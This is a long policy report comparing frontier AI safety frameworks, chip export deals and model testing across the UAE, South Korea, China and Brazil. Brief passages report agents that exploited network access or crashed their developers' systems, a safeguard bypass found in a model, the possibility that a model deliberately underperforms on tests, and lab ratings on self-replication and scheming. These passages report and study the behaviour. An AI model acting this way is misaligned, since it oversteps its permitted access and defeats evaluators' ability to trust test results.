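METR points out that safeguards on how people use a model work only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. A framework for an open-weight model therefore has to rely almost entirely on measures taken before release.

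### G42's framework

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company with no frontier model, published its framework in February 2025 with support from METR and SaferAI, two organisations that work on AI risk. METR breaks companies' frameworks down into nine elements, and G42's is one of only six that include all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. However, METR recorded only whether each element was present, and it had helped G42 write its framework.

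G42 set two thresholds at the start:

- **Biological threats.** The model enables someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, or it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model automates powerful attacks, on secured or unsecured targets, in a way that could cause critical damage.

The biological threshold resembles those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which also depend on whether a model would help people with little relevant training. The cyber threshold is harder to apply because "critical damage" could mean almost anything from a hospital losing its booking system for a day to a national blackout. California's law on frontier AI is clearer because it defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

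G42 has no threshold for chemical weapons or automated AI research. The company claimed in its press release to have one for autonomous decision-making, but its online summary, *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, lists autonomous operation only as a possible addition, along with advanced manipulation.

As a model becomes more dangerous, it moves up two scales of safeguards:

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft |
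|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures, and G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of users' requests, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Attacks by testers, release in stages | Encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

The passages that METR quotes don't make clear what security level 4, the highest, adds to level 3, since both must withstand state-backed thieves. Level 1 is useful because it limits open release to models with minimal hazardous abilities, a rule that would matter a great deal for a Chinese developer.

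G42 says that if a model approaches a threshold, the company will add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its release. METR also found conditions for stopping both release and development.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this and investigates breaches. According to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, its leaders are G42's chief responsible AI officer, its head of technology risk, its general counsel and its head of responsible AI. They are senior enough to delay a product, but they all work for the company selling it.

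The outside check is therefore important. G42 promised internal audits, an annual external review and a transparency report. If the year ran from publication, the first external review was due by February 2026, around the time the last phase of G42's plan was to begin. G42 promised to publish the report but only to "engage in" the reviews, so it could withhold an unfavourable one. Its online summary contains no findings from a review and no assessment of a named model against the thresholds. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether G42 followed its framework.

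G42 has been more open about testing in general. Fast Company Middle East reported that the company launched a public leaderboard comparing the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard doesn't commit G42 to withholding any of those models.

### Naver's two frameworks

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, published its first framework in 2024. The framework covers two dangers: loss of control, which Naver described as the "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, including for biochemical weapons.

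For loss of control, Naver sorted AI by capability, as it explains in Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)*. There were three classes:

- hyperscale AI, which needed no regular evaluation;
- frontier AI, with the best abilities available now or soon, which Naver would evaluate every three months, or earlier if performance rose sixfold;
- future AI, for which Naver would decide later.

A sixfold gain is hard to measure. A model that scores 20% on a test can't improve sixfold on it, since that would be 120%. Naver (2024) suggested using compute as an indicator, but that could miss gains from fine-tuning, which South Korea's compute threshold can also miss. The three-month rule was the better safeguard because it didn't depend on anyone noticing a gain.

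For misuse, Naver considered a system's purpose and how much it needed guardrails. A system designed to develop biochemical materials, for example, would presumably need tighter control than a general assistant. METR found five of its nine elements in this framework, including conditions for stopping a release. It did not find a capability threshold, protection of the model weights or conditions for stopping development.

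Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, moves from assessing models to assessing services. Naver argues that checking one model is no longer enough because it now builds services from several models, some of them from other companies. Edaily, a South Korean business news outlet, reports that the framework replaces a single standard based on performance with context, use and impact.

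The new framework protects three groups: users, the rest of society and the businesses around Naver's AI services. For each group, Naver considers threats to life and physical safety, economic losses and unjust discrimination. It then assigns each service a level of risk:

| Where people use the service | Possible harm | Level of risk | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An area of high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act | High | High | Impact assessment before launch, further tests afterwards |
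| An area of high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act | Low | Notable | Suitable safety measures in advance |
| Elsewhere | High | Notable | Suitable safety measures in advance |
| Elsewhere, for a narrow purpose | Low | Low | Basic safety measures, then fixes after launch |

A general-purpose service can't reach the highest level, however capable its model is. If Naver built a chatbot that could guide a beginner through making a toxin, the framework would require safety measures but not the impact assessment that a much weaker hiring tool could get.

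Naver's new text no longer includes the scale for loss of control or the three-month evaluations. It doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by AI, and it has no rule for when Naver must stop. It says only that Naver decides, after testing, whether a service meets its safety standards.

Oversight has improved, however. Naver created an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and its board's risk management committee now has the final say on safety matters. Naver also says it takes advice from independent experts and works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

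The change suits most of Naver's business, since a shopping agent is far more likely to mislead a customer than to help with a weapon. But Naver could have added service checks while keeping its old checks. It promised in the Seoul commitments to set thresholds for severe risks, and the new framework has none.

### Other developers in South Korea, the UAE and Brazil

Samsung Electronics also signed the Seoul commitments. In a footnote to an earlier edition of its comparison, METR (2025) says that Samsung published a similar document in response. METR didn't count it among the frontier safety policies, so its list is not a complete record of what companies have written about safety.

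LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the internet company Kakao and the start-up Upstage are not on the December list. None of them was among the original Seoul signatories either, so they hadn't promised to publish a framework. The South Korean government supports models by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and it could make publishing a framework a condition of that support without changing the law.

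TII, which makes the Falcon models, promised a framework in Seoul, but METR's December list included none from it. This matters more than it would for a company that keeps its models private, because TII publishes its models' weights. G42's rule that only models with minimal hazardous abilities qualify for open release would be a sensible starting point for TII.

METR's list has no Brazilian developer either. For a small company like Maritaca AI, whose models are far from the frontier, a full framework would probably be a waste of money. Brazilians who use ChatGPT or Gemini depend on the frameworks of OpenAI and Google, and both companies can change these without consulting the Brazilian government.

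### The Chinese companies' commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a joint set of promises drawn up by an industry alliance that works closely with the think tank CAICT. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, but not Moonshot AI.

The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has six points. Companies undertake to:

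- set up a safety team under a named leader and manage risks throughout development and use;
- have experts attack a model to find weaknesses before each release or update;
- protect training data and users' data;
- look for weaknesses in the computers and software that run the model;
- tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks;
- do research on safety at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

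The Chinese text resembles the Seoul commitments, as the Carnegie Endowment also noted, but the resemblance is much weaker on severe risk than on teams, testing and openness. It prioritizes testing how models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, and it does not mention weapons or cyberattacks carried out with AI.

Companies also agree to set "realistic safety risk baselines", including measures for open-source releases. A baseline could work as a capability threshold, but the text doesn't say what happens when a model falls short of it. Concordia AI likewise judged that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds.

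CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could collect good practice. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. By July 2025, DeepSeek and some other signatories had apparently published accounts of how they were carrying out their promises, but CAICT can't penalise companies that send it nothing.

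That month CnAISDA presented a revised version. Companies would now assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", prevent abuse in high-risk situations, and cooperate with other countries on safety. The revision omits the earlier reference to uncontrollable elements in agents, which was the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control.

DeepSeek's absence from this second round may be less significant than it seems, because CAICT's announcement names no company that signed the revision. The announcement presents the revision as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions and think tanks. CAICT planned to work with the companies on disclosure and testing to put the new version into practice.

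### Red and yellow lines

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, together with Concordia AI, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the Chinese document closest to a true frontier safety framework. Elmgren and colleagues note that the laboratory also released results from its own risk evaluations, building on international practice.

The framework uses two lines for each danger. A red line marks a risk that is intolerable, and a yellow line gives early warning before a model gets there. They create three zones:

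| Zone | Where the model stands | What its developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it with routine monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and control its release |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

Suppose the red line for biology were the ability to take a beginner through every step of making a pathogen, and the yellow line were the ability to reliably correct mistakes in a few difficult steps. A developer whose model reached the yellow line would have time to build better safeguards or decide against publishing the weights. With only a red line, the developer might not learn of the danger until the model had crossed it. The gap between the lines also leaves a margin for error, since tests can underestimate a model's abilities.

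The framework includes measures for the red zone, which the 17 companies' commitments lack, but it is not binding on any of those companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can apply it to its own models but cannot require DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models far more people use, to follow it.

### What Chinese developers publish with their models

A company can publish good safety tests without having a framework, but Chinese developers rarely do. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 of these releases had a published safety result for that specific model. Nine of the 31, or 1.1% of all the releases, had one by launch.

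The 3.6% figure probably overstates the problem. Arab48 explains that SemiAnalysis didn't apply a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. If Alibaba tested the largest of eight related models and published the result, the other seven would still count as releases without one. The sample also includes 116 research models, as well as releases from years when fewer people expected such reports. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies and stressed that companies may have run tests privately. It had no comparable figure for American developers.

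It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models.

In a general document about its models, DeepSeek says that it evaluates their safety, has testers attack them and is developing internal systems to manage risk. It also describes how it filters data with software and human reviewers, and admits that it can't prevent every false answer. These descriptions don't include results for particular models, such as how one responded to a request for help with malware.

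Companies are sometimes franker in their technical papers. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, an October 2026 newsletter, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found accounts in these papers of agents that exploited network access or crashed their developers' own systems. None described an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment or attacked an outsider. That could mean no such incident has happened in China, or that nobody has reported one. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

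Companies may also lose control of what they disclose. Z.ai published a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, all of which it said were already public, and later removed the list. Z.ai now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. The good reasons for keeping an unpatched flaw secret don't apply to flaws that are already public.

A developer's silence will matter more as models improve. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks that exploit them. If Chinese models trail by seven or eight months, one with similar abilities could appear around the end of 2026, possibly with open weights.

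### The policies compared

G42's framework is the only company policy of the four below with capability thresholds and a commitment to regular outside review.

| Part | G42, 2025 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | 17 Chinese companies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Loss of control, misuse | Harm to life, economic loss, discrimination | General safety risks, including uncontrollable agents |
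| Capability thresholds | Two, in words | None | None | None, but companies set "baselines" |
| Tests | Throughout a model's life | Every three months for frontier AI, or after a sixfold gain | Before and after a service's launch | Before each release or update |
| Safeguards | Four levels against misuse and four against theft | Depend on a system's use and its need for guardrails | Depend on a service's use and possible harm | General measures for data and computers |
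| Stopping rule | For release and development | For release | None | None |
| Outside review | Annual | No regular review | Advice from experts | None, only general "oversight of all stakeholders" |

### Independent grades

Some outsiders have graded Chinese companies on their safety policies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July on evidence up to 3 June. The seven experts who reviewed the 37 indicators included Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so the panel wasn't purely Western.

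The table compares the three Chinese companies with the highest-scoring American company and xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports which of them did not answer the institute's questionnaire.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
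| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | D- | No |

The institute found no published framework at any of the three Chinese companies, and said that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. The companies may therefore have received some credit for work that the filing rules required. xAI has published a framework with numerical thresholds but did only slightly better in that category, so the reviewers evidently considered more than whether a company had published a framework.

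Z.ai got credit for being more open than its Chinese peers and for preparing for incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported in December that the company was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Six months later, its grade in that area was an F, and its overall grade had fallen from D to D-. By then, the framework it had promised in Seoul was well over a year late.

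Reviewers criticised the Chinese companies' dependence on official guidance as "complete passivity". That is harsh, because the government can stop these companies from launching a product, and some may reasonably prefer to wait for its instructions. But as long as the official tests barely cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, those risks will go untested unless companies act on their own.

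Reviewers relied heavily on public evidence for the grades, so a secretive company scores badly even if its private work is good. The index also leaves out Moonshot and every company from South Korea, the UAE and Brazil, so G42 and Naver have no grade. METR's checklist doesn't show that G42 would get a good grade.

### Whether the promises bind anyone

Several companies have already weakened their frameworks. Naver dropped its loss-of-control scale without penalty. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. G42 modelled its policy on industry practice, so it could easily cite these companies' example if its own stopping rule became expensive.

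A serious argument for such changes is that a company that pauses alone may only lose the market to a less careful rival, leaving the world no safer. This argument is strongest for the leading company and much weaker for a follower that publishes its weights, because a second-best model that anyone can download can give attackers something they couldn't get from a better but closely guarded one.

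Bad publicity is the main penalty for breaking a safety promise, and it works best on companies that care about foreign opinion. G42 needs American partners, so it has a strong reason to look responsible. DeepSeek's F grade has no obvious effect on its business. Outsiders also need evidence of a breach before they can publicize it, and they can't get that evidence from a company that publishes no test results.

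The most direct remedy is to legally require companies to follow their own frameworks. California's law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The company still chooses its thresholds, but it violates the law if it breaks its own framework. None of the four countries has such a rule. South Korea's Article 32 comes closest, but it doesn't seem to require developers to publish anything.

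Such a law could backfire by encouraging companies to promise very little. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models guards against this by setting minimum content for frameworks. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk for each listed danger, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. G42 would probably have to rewrite its cyber threshold to qualify, and Naver's new framework, which has no thresholds, would have to add them.

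## Chip supply, state ownership and access to foreign models

A government can influence how developers handle frontier risk without passing a safety law. If it owns a developer, it can tell managers to test a model or withhold it. If its companies make the best chips, it can decide who gets them and on what terms. It can also order developers in its country to stop serving foreigners. In June 2026 an American order of this kind cut South Korea off from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The next month the United States gave the UAE much easier access to advanced chips.

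### Who owns the UAE's developers

The Emirati state has strong influence over both of the country's main developers. TII belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. G42 has private shareholders, including Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, but EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) describes it as a sovereign-backed national champion. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

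If G42 trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs the company, could probably stop its release faster than most regulators could. But he has no legal duty to do so, and he would be weighing the danger against the company's success. Outsiders might never learn that he had faced the decision.

Emirati stakes in foreign developers bring much less influence. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. When Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, no Gulf investor held the 5% stake that would have required the company to name it, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). A shareholder with less than 5% can ask questions about safety but has no power to delay a model's release.

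### The campus agreement and the chip licences

In May 2025, while President Trump was visiting Abu Dhabi, the UAE and US governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there. G42 is building the campus and will operate it with American companies. According to the announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, the campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and customers will face stricter checks. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reported that G42 would keep 20% of the chips in the deal and American companies would get the rest.

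In October 2025 the United States approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. G42 had to wait until 19 November, when the Commerce Department cleared it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.

That is enough to train a very large model. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second in training, about two and a half times the figure for an H100, 35,000 of them would reach South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. G42 has no frontier model, but a shortage of chips may soon no longer be the reason. The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

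A rule in force since 10 July 2026 went further. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who in the UAE can now receive advanced AI chips without an export licence:

- Emirati government agencies;
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and their subsidiaries;
- G42 and its cloud division Core42, but only until 6 April 2027.

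Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or separate approval. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that rely on government grants, so whether TII is exempt depends on how American officials classify it.

To keep their status after April, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for renewed approval. The rule doesn't specify what becoming a US company involves, but it might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about a sale to an American buyer. A sale would deprive the Emirati state of its most direct means of controlling a domestic developer.

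The exemption still stood in early November, but American policy was becoming less predictable. Later that month the Commerce Department introduced restrictions to stop companies evading chip controls through overseas data centres, and Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). The UAE was among nine American partners that pledged in November to protect sensitive AI technology.

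### Which chip conditions make models safer

The November 2025 approval required G42 to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* doesn't list them, so the best guide is what G42 and the two governments have said about the company's controls. Some of these would help to prevent theft or misuse of a powerful model, while others only serve American trade and export policy:

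| Measure | Status | Effect on theft or misuse of models |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded buildings, encryption, and servers kept apart from cameras and cooling systems | In use in 2025 | Makes it harder to steal model weights |
| Screening of customers, staff and visitors | In use in 2025 | Can keep out known criminals and spies |
| Ban on Chinese nationals working in the data centres | In use in 2025 | May close one route for espionage, but ignores everyone else |
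| Monitoring that can reveal very large training runs | In use in 2025 | Could alert officials to a new model before its release |
| Checks on where chips are and who is using them | Voluntary, in a pilot | Small, unless the misuse also breaks export rules |
| Licence requirement for certain end uses, such as weapons | Binding | Restricts chips for some dangerous projects |
| Matching Emirati investment in American data centres | Promised | None |
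| G42 and Core42 becoming US companies | One way to keep their status | None by itself |

Of these, protection against theft is the most valuable for reducing frontier risk. If OpenAI runs its best models in Abu Dhabi, the model weights will be stored on computers there, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. G42's announcement of an "assurance compute framework" says that the chips will operate in an environment developed under the guidance of both governments, with strict access controls and continuous logging.

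Monitoring training runs would also be useful, because it could reveal a powerful model that a company keeps private. Semafor reports that G42 can watch for changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is building a model large enough to worry national security officials. G42 would see that a run was large, but it couldn't tell from the size what the finished model could do.

G42 also plans to use cryptography to track the work on its clusters, so that American officials can verify who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, called this a voluntary framework. The framework's main purpose is to keep chips away from China. An approved customer could pass all these checks and still train a model good at designing pathogens and publish its weights.

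The July rule sets no condition on model testing either. The American government was in a strong position to ask for one, since almost all of the UAE's advanced chips come from a single American supplier. Requiring G42 to follow its own safety framework, with an outside review each year, would have imposed little burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) instead justifies the new status by the UAE's military support and its efforts to stop the diversion of American technology.

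### South Korea's 18 days without Mythos

Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations, through a security programme called Project Glasswing, because it feared that hackers would misuse the model. On 2 June 2026 it expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. The Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the internet security agency KISA, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom gained access and planned to use the model to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did.

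They had access to Mythos 5 for ten days. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026).

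American officials had at least two concerns. The first was that Amazon had reported a security weakness in the new model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model. The second was that a South Korean telecoms company with alleged links to China had been given early access to a new version of Mythos. Citing the Washington Post, the Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government had approved 111 organisations for early access, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including the telecoms company, without naming them for several days. Anthropic cancelled the telecoms company's access, but the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic's ability to protect the model.

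The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Claude on 30 June, and Korean companies expected to regain access, according to HuffPost Korea's *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제* (2026).

The order was arguably a safety measure. Officials had a powerful model taken off the market within days of learning of a possible flaw. South Korea's science ministry has no clear power to do the same under Article 32. But Korean defenders lost the model at the same moment as potential attackers, and their government had no say in the decision. South Korea's legal duties on foreign AI companies did not help, because they govern how a company serves Korean users but do not oblige it to keep serving them.

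The government could do little at first. A ministry official said the government was establishing the facts with Anthropic and discussing a response in a group led by the National Security Office. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for a tougher response that would use South Korea's place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Samsung and SK hynix are two of the world's three biggest makers of memory chips, so a threat to withhold them would get attention in Washington. But the threat is hard to believe because the two companies would lose their best customers by carrying it out.

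In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the ministry would further train existing South Korean models on security data to produce a cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). The model would give defenders a tool that no foreign government could switch off. But it could also help attackers, and it would very probably be too small for Article 32 to cover.

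### State money for South Korean models

In June 2025, a year before it lost access to Mythos, South Korea launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project to fund domestic models. The project is a contest that gives companies access to state-owned chips and eliminates the weakest teams. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the aim was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best systems. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage are still in the contest, and the ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027.

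Mythos made that target look out of reach. The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that models had improved far faster since its appearance in April and that the gap had widened. The ministry therefore designed a second and much larger programme, the frontier project. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, gives the main terms:

- The state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) as a shareholder, possibly through a special company.
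- About 3.9 trillion won of this will provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won will buy training data.
- Companies that take part must match the state's money with private funding.

The ministry planned to open a tender once the National Assembly approved the 2027 budget, choose a lead developer as early as February and start in March, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. The science ministry's share includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The published summary doesn't give a separate figure for the frontier project.

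The terms reported so far cover funding, chips, data and who may apply, and none makes the money conditional on a safety test. Bae gave defence against cyberattacks as one reason for the project, which is a reason to build a capable model but doesn't commit anyone to checking whether the model is dangerous.

The project could still produce the first South Korean model that Article 32 covers. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, a cautious figure for hardware newer than the GB300, 10,000 chips would pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold in about 116 days. If the model also met the other two conditions, the developer would submit its risk assessment to a ministry that is both its regulator and its part-owner.

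This position is awkward because a finding that the model was too dangerous to release would reduce the value of the state's own shares. President Lee Jae Myung has already called the planned model "a national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. But a shareholder can also require things that Article 32 doesn't, such as a test by the AI Safety Institute before release and a right to veto publication of the weights. The ministry could write both into the tender.

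### What China's authorities can still control

Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips. In May 2026 the US government confirmed that its licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). The November 2026 restrictions target the use of overseas data centres to get round the controls.

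These American rules may accidentally help Chinese regulators. If a Chinese company trained a model in a rented Malaysian data centre, Chinese officials couldn't inspect the computers and might not know about the run. Blocking such rentals would push more training back into China. Scarce chips also mean fewer companies can attempt the largest runs, so officials would have fewer data centres to watch.

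Export controls also make supervision harder in other ways. A company with smuggled chips has reason to hide how much computing power it owns, possibly from its own government too. Semafor reported in October 2025 that Beijing had told companies not to buy an Nvidia chip designed for China and had stepped up inspections at ports. If China ever adopted a compute threshold, such companies would be unlikely to report their training runs honestly. Scarcity also rewards developers who get more from each chip, and as they improve, training compute becomes a less reliable measure of a model's abilities.

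Whether a model's weights are openly released matters more than any of this. The US government could cut off access to Mythos worldwide because the weights were on computers Anthropic controlled. The Chinese government couldn't do the same with Kimi K3, because people run their own copies.

Open-weight models give foreign users a more secure supply. A South Korean company that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers in June 2026 would have noticed no interruption. Governments therefore face a trade-off between security of supply and safety, because the open release that stops anyone from withholding a model also stops anyone from recalling it.

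### What dependence means for a Brazilian regulator

Anthropic disabled its two models for all customers in June, so users in Brazil lost access to Fable 5 over a dispute that did not involve Brazil. A future regulator would have to plan for such interruptions, because the sudden loss of a foreign model could put people at risk if hospitals and banks had come to rely on it.

Dependence also weakens the regulator's main threat, which is to suspend a system. The more Brazilians rely on the system, the more suspending it would hurt Brazil, and the developer would know this.

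Data centres on Brazilian soil would give officials only limited help in overseeing foreign models. With a court order, officials could enter the building and turn off the servers, but the developer could go on serving Brazilian customers from another country. Officials also couldn't easily find out what a model was capable of from encrypted weights. They would need access to the model itself, in a version that testers can try to break, which only the developer can provide.

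Brazil might copy the way the United States dealt with the UAE, when American officials wrote their security demands into approvals that G42 badly wanted. When Brazilian ministries buy AI services or offer incentives for data centres, they could ask for test results in advance, access for Brazilian testers and several months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model. A notice requirement would give little protection against a sudden order from Washington, so important services would also need a second model, perhaps an open-weight one. Trump's threatened tax could weaken Brazil's bargaining position if it made American companies less keen to build there.

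### Domestic control or another competitor

Sung Kim, the chief executive of Upstage, argued for domestic models a few days after the American order. Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI* reports him as saying that AI had become a "strategic national asset" and that countries that control the underlying technology can cut others off at any time. For safety, the main attraction of domestic models is that a government has more power over developers at home than over foreign ones. Its security agencies would also keep access to their AI tools in a crisis.

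The case against new national AI projects is that each one adds a competitor to a race. Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU are also investing in domestic models and computing, as Park notes. Developers who are behind and have orders to catch up will be tempted to spend less time on testing, and any government that considered a pause would have more rivals to persuade. More companies would also hold the weights of powerful models, which someone could steal.

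This objection is stronger the closer the new competitor gets to the leading American developers. They are unlikely to hurry because of a company a year behind them, so an average South Korean model would probably do little to speed up the race. It could still spread dangerous abilities if its developer published the weights. The frontier project is meant to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, and if it succeeded, it would make both problems more likely.

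The argument for control is limited because a government that builds a model controls only that model. Its citizens will keep using foreign models if they are better, and attackers will use whatever works. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects even South Korean companies and public bodies to choose the most capable domestic model, which makes him doubt the need for two state programmes (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Having the computers at home doesn't guarantee access either. In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE, and in September the company said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in one of them.

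Losing access to Mythos is a good reason to have a reliable fallback, and a decent domestic model or a downloaded open-weight one would be enough for most purposes. It is a weaker reason to build a frontier model, because the safety benefit of doing so depends on the government using its power over the developer. The UAE already owns or backs its developers, but neither its laws nor the published terms of its chip deals require them to test models for dangerous abilities. South Korea still has time to do better. One per cent of its frontier project's 4.7 trillion won would be 47 billion won, more than twice the largest annual budget the ministry was planning for its AI Safety Institute in 2024.

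## What safety tests of models from these countries have found

In published tests, the best Chinese models carried out much of a simulated cyberattack, though less reliably than the best American ones. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Evidence on biological weapons and loss of control is more limited, and much of it comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

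### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures how much of a harmful task a model can do. Testers choose a task such as breaking into a practice network, give the model an attacker's tools, switch off its safeguards where they can, and count how often it succeeds. In a refusal test, testers send the model harmful requests and count how many it turns down.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores developers on how their models handle direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Z.ai gets 95.3, Alibaba 85.7 and DeepSeek 50.5, compared with 96.2 for OpenAI. DeepSeek's low score doesn't mean its models can give more useful help with weapons than OpenAI's, because a model that tried to answer every request could score badly even if its answers were useless. Z.ai's high score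 isn't very reassuring for its open-weight models, since users can train them to stop refusing.

In a capability test, success is stronger evidence than failure, because a model can fail for reasons other than lacking the skill. If it fails to break into a network, for example, the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

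Test scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's main cyber test counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. If a model succeeds in 30% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it would pass about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). This scoring is fair because a real attacker can usually try again.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's ratings

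Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models against the yellow and red lines in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports tests of 18 models in seven risk areas. Eight of the models were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. No model crossed a red line.

| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All below the yellow line |
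| Uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Deception and scheming | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
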